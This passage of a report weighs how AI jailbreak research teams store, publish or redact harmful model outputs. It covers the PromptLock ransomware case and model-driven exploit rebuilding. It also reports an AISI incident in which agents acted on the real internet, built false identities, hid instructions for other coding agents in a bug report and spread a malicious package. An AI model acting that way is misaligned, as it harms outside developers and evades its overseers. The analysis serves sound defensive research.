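| Premium customers | Possibly the file itself, and tools to search for such files | Nothing, unless they belong to the uploader's group |

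Sharing a generic script through VirusTotal can help antivirus companies learn to detect it, but sharing an exploit for an unpatched vulnerability could give the code to many organisations before the vendor has a fix. VirusTotal limits its search tools to what it calls qualified customers, but the uploader doesn't choose these customers and can't make them delete what they have downloaded.

Private Scanning keeps files on VirusTotal's own systems and deletes them after a set period, usually 24 hours. The uploader must use a separate form, and a file stops being private if anyone also submits it through the standard service. By default, every member of the uploader's group with access to Private Scanning can open the analysis and download from it. The uploader can restrict this access only after the report exists, so a team that shares a university subscription will briefly expose the payload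 to other departments. VirusTotal also runs the file in its own test machines. The uploader can choose whether these have internet access, and should turn it off for a payload that tries to contact other computers.

A jailbreak team is most likely to use VirusTotal to find out whether antivirus products detect its code, but Private Scanning leaves out the antivirus verdicts. To measure detection without sharing the code, a team can install several antivirus products on isolated machines and scan the payloads there. This takes more work and covers fewer products, and products that rely on an online service will perform worse without a connection. If the team only wants to know whether VirusTotal already has a file, it can search for the file's hash without uploading anything.

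### PromptLock

The NYU case began as an attempt to show that a language model could run a ransomware attack without a human operator. Washington Square News (2025), NYU's student newspaper, reported that the project started in late July 2025 and the team finished its evaluation by the end of August.

The prototype, Ransomware 3.0, contains prompts for a language model instead of finished attack code. When it runs, it sends these prompts to a model and executes the scripts the model returns. The first scripts list the computer's files, and the model picks out the sensitive ones. Further scripts steal, encrypt or destroy those files, and the model writes a ransom note. Raz and colleagues tested it on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, all of which they had set up themselves. The encryption code succeeded in 85% of runs and the destruction code in 95%.

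The researchers say they used no jailbreak. They worded each request to look like a legitimate task and never showed the model the whole attack. This disguise might still count as a jailbreak under a broad definition. The larger of their two models refused some of the requests for destructive code before complying. Whether or not they used a jailbreak, the researchers had the same storage problem as a jailbreak study.

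The NYU team uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing, lead author Md Raz explained in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. The team did not clearly mark it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The security company ESET (2025) found the files, named them PromptLock and announced them as the first known AI-powered ransomware on 26 August (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025).

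ESET's Anton Cherepanov, who discovered the program, said in a company interview that he checks new VirusTotal uploads every day for unknown threats. He extracted the prompts that the program sends to the model, and ESET published a picture of one. Anyone who obtains malware of this kind can read its prompts, so a team that stores it has to protect the prompts and the program together.

Some later accounts exaggerate ESET's mistake. In its announcement, ESET described PromptLock as probably a proof of concept or unfinished work and said nobody had seen it in a real attack, but iTnews reported that ESET had taken the files for functional ransomware by malicious actors. ESET did not know who had made PromptLock. According to CyberScoop, it could tell only that the uploader was in the United States.

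The NYU researchers then contacted ESET, which corrected its announcement on 3 September. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from NYU's Tandon engineering school, dates the discovery of the mistake to two days after the announcement, so ESET may have known for several days before it updated the page. A comment on the upload, which VirusTotal allows, or a contact address inside the program could have prevented the confusion.

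#### Whether the team released a usable sample

Raz and colleagues wrote in their paper that "no usable ransomware samples were released". NYU described the prototype as "non-functional outside of the contained lab environment" in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. Yet ESET had obtained seven files from VirusTotal, four for Linux and three for Windows.

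The claims are compatible if "usable" means that the files would work unchanged on a stranger's computer. The prototype needs a language model to write its code, and in the experiments that model ran on a server in the laboratory. Cherepanov also judged the version he saw to be no serious threat. ESET believed this version still lacked its destruction function, so the uploaded files may have been less complete than the version in the paper.

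But the missing server is a weak safeguard. Raz and colleagues designed the prototype to work with many models, and they warn in the paper that attackers could run a suitable one on ordinary hardware. A skilled person with the program and its prompts would have had much less left to build. The paper does not mention the upload, and a reader who saw only its statement on disclosure would reasonably conclude that the program had never left the laboratory. An accurate statement would have disclosed the upload and explained what the files could and could not do.

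The team also withheld material it considered dangerous. Raz told CyberScoop that this included scripts and requests to the model, because attackers might use them. However, the uploaded program contained prompts, which partly defeated that precaution.

Raz nevertheless called the upload "a stroke of luck". No major antivirus product had detected the program, and ESET's announcement led defenders to discuss it and prepare. ESET gave the files detection names, and Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* later explained to that company's customers how the program worked. The team could have had most of these benefits by sending the program to antivirus companies with an explanation, and it would then have chosen the recipients and the date. Instead, the publicity forced the team to announce the project earlier than planned.

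### The July 2026 incident at AISI

AISI tests what advanced models can do, including whether they can carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

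#### How the code got out

The agents did not break out of their test environment. AISI had isolated them from its other systems but had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In his commentary *Incident Report*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the lack of network restrictions the most surprising part of the case.

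In the most serious run, Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account and proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities to persuade the project's maintainers to accept the change, and sent them emails and files. It hid instructions in a public bug report, where another company's coding agent might have read and followed them. Agents in later runs found and used the messages and accounts it left on GitHub.

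A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A suspicious outsider ran it in an isolated environment, and Willison notes that the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting harm.

#### Detection and clean-up

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the proposed change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring, since the evaluation had no monitoring of its own. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

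Later that day AISI disabled access to the tested models for all its users and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, and the two organisations removed the material the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users the agents had dealt with. AISI also contacted the other affected parties. At publication, it was still working out the scope of a planned independent review by METR, an evaluation group.

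AISI then checked whether the same thing had happened before. Its staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated searches and expert reading. They also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations, containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

#### What changed

AISI decided to add the detailed network controls from its other evaluations to its simulated networks. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. AISI also began introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved within its intended limits. On 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

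For a jailbreak team, the first of these changes matters most. If a payload needs to contact a server, the team can run a local imitation of it, and it can download any tools it needs before the test begins. The invented team only has to see whether each program does its harmful job, so it has no reason to connect the test machines to the internet.

Planning to block internet access is not enough, however. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Each time, a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic notified everyone affected and set requirements for outside partners before they can run unreleased models that lack safeguards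 against cyberattacks.

Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. Checking the connection beforehand takes far less work. Before each batch of tests, the invented team should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and run no payloads if the attempt succeeds.

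## Does publishing working code help attackers or defenders more?

Whether publishing working code helps attackers or defenders more depends mainly on the kind of payload. An exploit published before users can install a fix probably helps attackers more. Publishing generic malware helps neither side much, because similar code is already easy to find. Exploits for patched flaws are the hardest to judge, and the answer is changing quickly because language models can now rebuild many of them from the published fix.

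Specialists were arguing about this long before language models could write code. They disagreed mostly about offensive security tools, which are programs that imitate attacks and that their developers give away so that companies can test their own defenses. Litvak wrote in *VB2020* (2020) that very little evidence existed for either side. More evidence has appeared since, though most of it concerns exploits, not generic malware.

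### The case for publishing

Defenders can use a working exploit to test their protection. A company's security staff can run it on an isolated machine to see whether their monitoring software raises an alarm, which they can't do with only a written description of the flaw. Anyday Security (2026) argues in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* that staff can't trust a detection rule they have never tried against a real exploit. Anyday supplies exploits to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

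Public exploits also help people write those detection rules, which describe the traces an attack leaves in a system's logs. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents Encore, a program that reads a public exploit, without running it, and produces rules from it. In tests on recorded attacks against 45 flaws, most of them in web applications, the rules detected attacks on 43. For 12 of the flaws, the rules recognised the harmful content or action itself, and these rules raised no false alarms on 27,081 harmless requests. In the remaining detections, the rules only flagged requests to the vulnerable part of a website, so an analyst would have to check them.

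Encore needs the exploit because the official public descriptions of the flaws leave out most of the detail. The rules contained 136 specific values, such as web addresses and file names, and the descriptions mentioned only five.

Publishing the code also exposes false or inflated claims, because readers can check whether code that a judge model rated harmful actually runs.

Publishing outputs also helps researchers with little money, who can study them for free when repeating the experiment would be too expensive. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test of Chrome exploits, a single run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. Three runs on each of the 41 flaws would therefore cost about $25,000, and most researchers had no access to that model.

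Most of these benefits don't require giving the code to everyone. An antivirus company can test a private copy, and a few independent experts can check a claim. A team could also run a program like Encore and publish only the resulting rules, although the rules reveal part of the attack. This argument is weakest for researchers without money or connections, because a committee that approves access may turn away people it has never heard of.

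The benefits also go mainly to organisations with skilled security staff. HITB's *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why*, an abstract for a conference talk in favour of publishing, names the "more mature detection community" as the group that gains. A small hospital without such staff would face the extra attackers but have to wait for its software suppliers to pass on any benefit.

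### The case for withholding

Unskilled attackers can copy a published payload, and nobody can withdraw it. Supporters of withholding code want attackers to do all the work of developing their own tools.

Slow patching helps attackers. Shoaib and colleagues note that attackers began trying to exploit the Heartbleed flaw in widely used encryption software within a day of its disclosure. Patching by owners of popular websites levelled off after about two weeks.

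Supporters of publishing reply that serious attackers, such as criminal groups and intelligence services, already write or buy their own exploits, so secrecy may hinder defenders more than it hinders these attackers. Language models have strengthened this argument, because an attacker may be able to use one to rebuild a withheld exploit for little money.

Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), which announces a study of 473 exploited vulnerabilities by Kenna and the Cyentia Institute, reports that exploits released before a patch did not make companies treat the flaw as more urgent. This contradicts an older argument for publishing exploits, that they frighten companies into fixing the flaw. Kenna sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, but this finding doesn't obviously help its business.

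### Evidence from past attacks

Most flaws never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 publicly listed vulnerabilities over six years and searched two common collections of exploit code. Only about 4.1% of the vulnerabilities had a public exploit within a year. When one did appear, the median delay was two days, but the mean was 91 days because some exploits came much later. So if a jailbreak study produces an exploit for an ordinary flaw, publishing it would probably give attackers something that isn't already public.

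Most vulnerabilities with public exploit code have also not been used in a known attack. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026 until late October 2026. In the largest group, which contained 84,790 vulnerabilities from thousands of software makers, 4.75% had public exploit code and 1.49% had been used in a known attack. Even if every attacked vulnerability in the group had public code, attackers would have used fewer than a third of those with public code. The true share is lower because many attacks use unpublished code.

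We can't tell from these percentages whether publication causes attacks. Researchers and attackers both prefer flaws in popular software, so the same flaws would tend to have both published exploit code and attacks even if neither led to the other.

#### Disclosure and the timing of attacks

Studies that follow flaws over time give better evidence, and they suggest that attacks come sooner and in greater numbers after a flaw becomes public. Bilge and Dumitras, as summarised in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), used security data from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. These attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Mitra and Ransbotham's 2015 study, which Mosk cites, found that disclosure makes attacks happen earlier in a flaw's life.

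Both studies examine the disclosure of a flaw, which usually includes a description and often a patch. An exploit adds to that information, so its own effect must be smaller than the whole rise after disclosure, though how much smaller is unknown.

The Kenna and Cyentia study comes closer to measuring the effect of the code. When exploit code appeared before the patch, attackers gained an average advantage of 47 days. A related report from the same partners, *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v7*, compares how fast several hundred organisations fixed flaws with how fast attacks spread. Defenders stayed ahead for most of the period when the patch came first, but largely lost that lead when the exploit did. Some of this difference may arise because people sometimes publish exploits for flaws that criminals are already attacking. Even so, the order matters enough that a team should treat its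 exploits for unpatched flaws separately from the rest.

#### More exploits without more attacks

One recent finding favours publishing. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American companies early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared 13 of these companies with 26 other large companies outside China. The Glasswing companies disclosed many more flaws than before, and the number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, but the number of their flaws that attackers exploited within three months did not change.

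Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws, so a new exploit may replace another instead of causing an extra attack. The result has two weaknesses as evidence about publishing. Attacks are so rare that the data rule out a doubling but not a moderate increase. The extra flaws also came from companies searching their own code, so attackers may have had little interest in them. A jailbreak team's exploits could interest attackers more, especially if the team chose well-known targets.

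#### Attackers' use of free tools

Evidence about generic malware is more limited. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), Litvak collected 129 open-source attack tools and looked for them in malware samples and security reports. To find tools that nobody had noticed, he compiled dozens of code libraries in many ways and searched a malware database for the resulting patterns. Users of the tools ranged from minor criminals to teams working for governments. PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that they most often adopted code for hiding a program inside another program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely.

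Skilled groups therefore copy free code too, although they could write their own. This weakens the claim that publication helps only beginners, but it doesn't show how many attacks would have failed without the free tools. Copying can also make malware easier to detect. Litvak used the same code patterns to write rules that detect malware containing these libraries, and defenders can do this for any public tool.

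### Models that rebuild exploits from patches

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. A skilled person can compare the software before and after the fix, find the mistake, and write an exploit for machines that haven't been updated. This used to take long enough to give users some time to update. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. In several tests in 2026, language models did the same work in hours.

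#### A crash is only part of an exploit

Reports of jailbreak evaluations often call code an "exploit" even when it only crashes a program. To turn a crash into a working exploit that can read private files or run commands, the author must control what happens in memory and then get past protections designed to contain the damage.

Lee and Brumley measured this distance by dividing the work into 16 capabilities. The easiest is reaching the faulty code, and the hardest is running code of the attacker's choice. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws, for example by causing a crash, but never ran its own code. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 but did not run its own code in the main test. Mythos Preview triggered 37 and ran its own code on 18. Counting only crashes would have made the three models look much more alike.

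#### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

The Firefox experiment by Xiao and colleagues used 18 flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. For each flaw, the models received the code changes that fixed it and the old and new versions of the program. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Users had waited a median of 19 days between the publication of these fixes and the release that contained them. But the models attacked a standalone version of the JavaScript component, so they didn't have to get past the browser's other protections.

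Xiao and colleagues then tested the models on 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code for it, so the models had to work from the compiled programs and Microsoft's short public notices. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws. With eight, it gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine, at about $2,000 per exploit. In Microsoft's update service for company computers, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, and forced restarts come on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that all eight exploits would have been ready before any of those devices received the update.

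Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. A research team therefore shouldn't rely on such ratings to judge which exploits are safe to publish.

#### Epoch AI's test with a downloadable model

Mythos Preview was available only to selected users, but the research group Epoch AI got similar results from GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports attacks on six Firefox releases. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Firefox's maker, Mozilla, publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users and describes them there as ordinary improvements. GLM 5.3 had to pick out the security fixes itself and decide which to use.

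GLM 5.3's task was to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. The model succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October, from version 156.0 to 158.0.1. It had up to 48 hours per release, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

That price excludes most of the work, as Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the most recent releases also needed a second, previously unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported to Mozilla and Firefox 159.0 fixed. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, although Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

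The test needed no jailbreak. Epoch AI described the task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company providing the model refused or blocked the requests.

#### Anyday's test of more than 200 flaws

Anyday Security gave GLM 5.3 the patch and official notice for each of hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. Anyday says the model "exploited" more than 200 of them at a median cost of $25.42, but that count includes any result that reached at least a repeatable crash. Anyday doesn't say how many were working exploits. It found no public equivalent for 80% of the ones that were.

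In the detailed example, GLM 5.3 triggered a flaw in Linux's networking code, and Anyday's own software system then developed this into full control of the machine for $48.65. Someone who had only downloaded the model wouldn't have had that system. The test is still useful evidence that triggering a patched flaw has become cheap, but the $25 figure is a poor estimate of what a complete attack costs.

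| Test | Model | Targets | Flaws triggered | Working exploits | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Brumley | Mythos Preview | 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 37 | 18 | $204 per run |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mythos Preview | 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 14 | 8 | No figure |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mythos Preview | 21 flaws in the Windows core | 18 | 8 | About $2,000 per exploit |
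| Ament and colleagues | GLM 5.3 | 6 Firefox releases | No separate count | Attacks on all 6 | About $1,000 per release, after more than $100,000 of research |
| Anyday Security | GLM 5.3 | Hundreds of flaws in browsers and operating systems | More than 200 | No figure | Median of $25.42 |

### Does cheap rebuilding make withholding pointless?

Withholding a working exploit may seem to achieve nothing if anyone can rebuild it from a patch for $1,000. Attackers have noticed this too. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google uncovered an AI system designed to turn patches into exploits.

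The argument fails for unpatched flaws, because attackers have no fix to study. They could still find these flaws themselves, and better models make this more likely, but they would have to search a whole program instead of a few changed lines. Publishing the invented team's five exploits for unpatched flaws would save them that search.

Withholding an exploit for a patched flaw still delays attackers, which gives more users time to install the fix. A published exploit is free and works within minutes, while rebuilding one takes money, some skill and at least several hours. The delay helps most just after a patch appears, when many people are about to update. It only postpones the danger for machines that nobody will ever update.

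This delay depends on which models attackers can use. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If only a restricted model can write an exploit today, a downloadable one may be able to write it about half a year later. The gap is an average across tests and a rough guide for any single exploit, but it suggests that a team should review a decision to withhold code every few months.

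Generic malware is different again, because an attacker doesn't need a patch to produce it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience supports their result, since it encountered no refusals. A criminal who wants an ordinary malicious script can ask a downloadable model for one, so withholding the invented team's 100 scripts would probably prevent few attacks.

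The low cost of rebuilding an exploit also weakens the case for publishing it, because a security team that wants to test its defences against a patched flaw can generate an exploit from the fix. As that cost falls, the public copy matters less to both attackers and defenders. The people who still depend on it are those with the least money and skill, including the poorer researchers whom supporters of openness want to help and the unskilled attackers who supporters of withholding fear will copy the code.

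### A simple estimate

A team can compare its payloads with a rough formula:

extra attacks = would-be users × share with no equivalent × share of targets still exposed

"Would-be users" are people who would find the published code and want to attack someone with it. The "share with no equivalent" is the proportion of them who couldn't get or make something just as good. The last term is the proportion of possible targets on which the code still works. If each person attacks one random target, the formula gives the number of attacks that succeed because of the publication.

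The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 would-be users per payload. A "fresh" exploit attacks a recently patched flaw that 40% of targets still have.

| Payload | Share with no equivalent | Share still exposed | Extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic script | 0.02 | 1 | 20 |
| Fresh exploit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 200 |
| Fresh exploit, when models can rebuild it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Exploit for an unpatched flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 500 |
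| Exploit for an old flaw that few machines still have | 0.5 | 0.05 | 25 |

Publishing the generic script, which works on every target, adds only 20 attacks because nearly everyone who wants such a script can find another. Publishing the fresh exploit adds 200. If models let most would-be users rebuild the exploit, so that only a tenth have no equivalent, that number falls to 40. Withholding the exploit then prevents far fewer attacks, but still twice as many as withholding the generic script.

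A team can search public exploit collections for an equivalent, and the affected vendor may know how many customers have installed the fix, but the number of would-be users is mostly guesswork. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System is a partial substitute. It gives every publicly listed vulnerability a daily estimate of the chance that someone will exploit it within 30 days. Mosk found that after the Glasswing companies' disclosures rose, these scores predicted more attacks on the companies, but the number of known attacks did not increase. The scores are therefore better for ranking a team's exploits than for predicting how many attacks will follow.

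The results for separate payloads can't simply be added together. Mostly the same people would use one keystroke recorder as another, so 100 similar scripts don't cause 100 times the harm of one.

The formula also leaves out how serious each attack is. Twenty attacks on hospital equipment could be worse than 200 on home computers. It doesn't account for repeated use of the code either, and one criminal with an automated tool may attack thousands of machines. It may also overstate the harm by counting every attack as additional, when attackers with limited time may be switching from one exploit to another.

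The benefits to defenders are also missing. Publication could prevent more attacks than it causes if it leads to detection rules that stop attacks with similar code. This seems most plausible for generic malware, where defenders can look for the same patterns in many programs. The timing is less favourable for new exploits. Shoaib and colleagues studied 45 flaws, 37 of which eventually received a published detection rule. For 33 of those 37, a public exploit came first, by a median of 22 days. Encore could shorten that interval, but only for organisations that use such a tool.

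### Lowering the stakes by choosing old flaws

A team can reduce the possible harm before it generates any code by testing the model only on flaws that have had a patch for a long time. This lowers the last term of the formula. With the invented figures above, an exploit for a flaw that 5% of machines still have adds 25 attacks, compared with 500 for a flaw with no patch.

ExploitBench follows this approach. It tests models on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, all reported in 2024 or later. Each already had a fix, which Lee and Brumley gave to the model. They packaged the vulnerable versions with the tools needed to repeat the test, and pinned every component to its original date so that later researchers will get the same software. Anyone can download these packages, but someone who wants a working exploit still has to produce it.

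The flaws could still do harm despite their age. V8 also runs in Edge and every other browser built on Chrome's open-source code, and in Node.js, which many websites use on their servers. Some of these products may receive a V8 fix later than Chrome does. Exploits for such flaws also have value, since Google's v8CTF programme offers $10,000 for the first one that works against the version of V8 then in use, even if the flaw is already public. A team should check the other products that share a component as well as the best-known one.

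For their Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues included only flaws whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days. A fixed waiting period is easy to apply and to explain in a paper. However, 90 days suits a browser that updates itself much better than a medical device that may go years without an update, so a team working on systems that are updated less often would need a longer period or a different target.

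Testing models on old flaws makes some results less informative, because a model may have read about a flaw, or even seen an exploit for it, during training. Xiao and colleagues avoided this in their Windows test by choosing flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended, but this meant the fixes were only months old when they published. Giving a model the patch also tests only whether it can exploit a known flaw, so researchers can't use this method to study how well models discover new ones.

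These drawbacks matter less to a jailbreak study, which mainly tests whether the model will do something its safeguards should prevent. If a model complies with a request for an exploit of a 2024 flaw, its safeguards have failed whether or not the flaw still threatens anyone. The invented team could have requested only exploits of old flaws and still measured its 30% attack success rate. But it would have had to test each result on current software, since models sometimes exploit a different flaw from the one requested.

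## Removing or disabling the dangerous parts

Redaction means removing or disabling parts of an output before publishing it. How well it protects people depends on how hard it is for an attacker to restore those parts, and language models have made some of that work much easier. The forms below are ordered only approximately from lightest to heaviest, because a disabled program still contains nearly all its code, while pseudocode contains none.

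### Removing target details

The lightest redaction removes details that tie the code to a target, such as the name and version of the vulnerable software, server addresses and file names. A reader can still follow the program's logic, but can't test an exploit without knowing which software to install.

An attacker has to identify the target, which may be easy if the exploit uses commands or web addresses unique to one product. If the authors remove those too, they take away what defenders need. Encore, the program that turns exploits into detection rules, depended on such details. In a generic script, the only missing detail may be the address of the attacker's own server, which any attacker would replace anyway.

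### Cutting key functions

Authors can print most of a program and leave out the function, or block of code, that does the harm, such as encrypting files. Readers can see how the program is organised but can't confirm that it worked. An attacker has to write the missing function, which once took a programmer, but filling gaps in code is now one of the most common uses of language models. Two benchmarks have tested whether models will do it for malicious programs.

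*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) includes 100 completion tasks built from malicious code from GitHub. In 80 of them, a comment describing what the missing code did replaces part of a program, averaging 3.8 lines and at most 17. The other 20 give the model only the opening of a function and a description. Eleven models released between 2022 and 2024 refused 15% of the tasks on average, compared with 40% when asked to write malicious programs from a description. A judge model rated 81% of the completions harmful, but it counted any attempt to fill the gap as harmful because the surrounding program was malicious, and nobody ran the completed code.

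JAWS-Bench, by Saha and colleagues, did run them. It reuses the 100 tasks from RMCBench and adds 180 larger projects, each with several files and one missing function. The table compares the results with those of agents that started from a written request and an empty folder.

| What the agent received | Judged harmful | Also free of syntax errors | Also ran without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written request only | 58% | 52% | 27% |
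| One file with a gap | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Several files with one function missing | 74% | 60% | 31% |

The 4% figure overstates how effective cutting functions is. In about half of the single-file runs, the agent's editing tool failed at least once to find the text it was supposed to replace, and in about 11% of runs the problem lasted until the end. An attacker could get around this by pasting in the missing lines by hand.

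The larger projects are a better guide for a jailbreak team because a language model wrote them, as it would have written the team's payloads. The agents did about as well with these projects as with a written request alone. The small difference between 31% and 27% means little, because the tasks and the set of models differed slightly. Cutting one function from generic malware therefore probably gives almost no protection, since an attacker with a capable model may not need the rest of the program either. By the same reasoning, publishing the incomplete script gives that attacker little extra help.

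These tests don't show that every redacted program is easy to restore, because an author can remove far more than four lines and doesn't have to describe them. The 31% is also not a count of working payloads, because nobody checked for the harmful effect. Saha and colleagues checked the original projects with code analysis software, VirusTotal and their own reading, which doesn't establish how many of the complete projects would have run.

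However, the models in both tests are old, and current ones write better code. Refusals are not a dependable barrier either. When Saha and colleagues told agents to check each task for possible harm first, compliance rates fell by about 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models they tested, but an attacker running a downloadable model would leave that instruction out.

Exploits make up a small part of both benchmarks, so the results reveal little about them. The part removed from an exploit may be the hardest to write. Lee and Brumley found that some models can trigger a crash but can't turn it into a working exploit. Removing the steps that follow a crash could therefore stop people who have only weaker models, at least for some months. The remaining code would still show everyone where the flaw is, so this is a poor choice for an unpatched flaw.

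### Replacing code with pseudocode

Pseudocode describes a program's steps in ordinary language that a computer can't run. Readers can judge from it whether the method makes sense and is new, but they have to trust that real code existed and worked.

An attacker who has only pseudocode still has to write the whole program, although detailed pseudocode makes a good prompt for a model. Chen and colleagues also asked models to translate 91 complete malicious programs into another programming language, and the models refused only 7% of these requests on average. Neither benchmark tested turning pseudocode into code, but agents that can produce running malware from a short request would presumably do at least as well with a list of steps. A one-sentence summary reveals less than a page of pseudocode and is enough for most readers of a jailbreak paper.

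Replacing code with pseudocode is a better safeguard for exploits than for scripts. An exploit that corrupts memory often depends on exact values, which pseudocode can omit, and it fails if one is wrong. A script that copies documents to a server has few such values, so a description of its steps leaves out little that someone would need to rewrite it.

### Disabling the program file

A team can also publish a nearly complete program in a form that won't start. The largest example is SOREL-20M, a dataset that the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released in December 2020 for training malware detectors. It has measurements of nearly 20 million Windows programs from 2017 to 2019 and disabled copies of the 9.9 million malicious ones (Harang and Rudd, 2020).

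#### What Sophos changed

Every Windows program has a header, information that Windows reads before it runs the program. One field in the header gives the type of processor the program needs. Another gives the subsystem, which identifies the file as a text-based program, a graphical application or a driver, according to the programmers' reference site OSDev Wiki. Sophos set both fields to zero and left all the malicious instructions in place. Windows won't start the program because the header no longer specifies a processor or environment.

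The change is reversible. Sophos AI's announcement of the release, *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020), describes the change as a way to prevent accidental execution and says that restoring a file takes "knowledge, skill, and time". Sophos also thought the release was safe enough because the malware had circulated for some time, the servers that had controlled it were probably gone, antivirus products would probably recognise most of the files, and attackers had easier sources of malware.

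Only the last of these reasons applies to a jailbreak team, and only to its generic malware. The team's payloads are new, so antivirus products may not recognise them, and they don't depend on a criminal's abandoned server. A team that disables its payloads as Sophos did still needs its own argument that the release is safe.

#### Research on disabled files

Disabled files are suitable for static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. Researchers can use the files in SOREL-20M to try new kinds of measurement, which they couldn't do with EMBER, an older dataset that contained only measurements its makers had already extracted. *Binary-30K* (2025), a collection for training models to analyse programs, includes 365 malware files from SOREL-20M.

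Harang and Rudd left the harmless programs out of the dataset because of possible copyright problems. Researchers can therefore use it to test how much of the malware a new detection method catches, but they need other files to test how often the method raises false alarms.

Disabling malware also leaves a mark that can mislead a detector. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), EMBER's measurements include both fields that Sophos altered. A detector trained on disabled malware and ordinary harmless programs could therefore score well just by checking those fields for zeros. Researchers can avoid this by using the header information that Sophos recorded before changing the files.

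Nobody can learn what malware does when it runs from a disabled file. This matters more for a jailbreak study than for a detection study, because readers of a jailbreak study most want to check that the payload works.

#### Why scripts are harder to disable

Sophos's method suits compiled programs, which consist of processor instructions in a strict file format. The operating system checks the format before running the program, so a small change can keep it from running and leave almost everything else for researchers to study. Most people also can't read the instructions or copy a useful piece out of them.

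A script is plain text that another program runs, and it needs no such header. An author can add a deliberate error, but anyone who can read the script may be able to fix the error, and a language model can do so in seconds. If an author breaks the script in enough places to make repair difficult, readers can't learn much from it.

Existing datasets differ in whether they disable the malicious code. In *MOTIF*, Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) disabled 3,095 malware files with Sophos's method and discarded every file that wasn't a Windows program. Datadog distributes the Python and JavaScript packages in its *malicious software packages dataset* as encrypted archives with a published password, so anyone who opens one has the original code.

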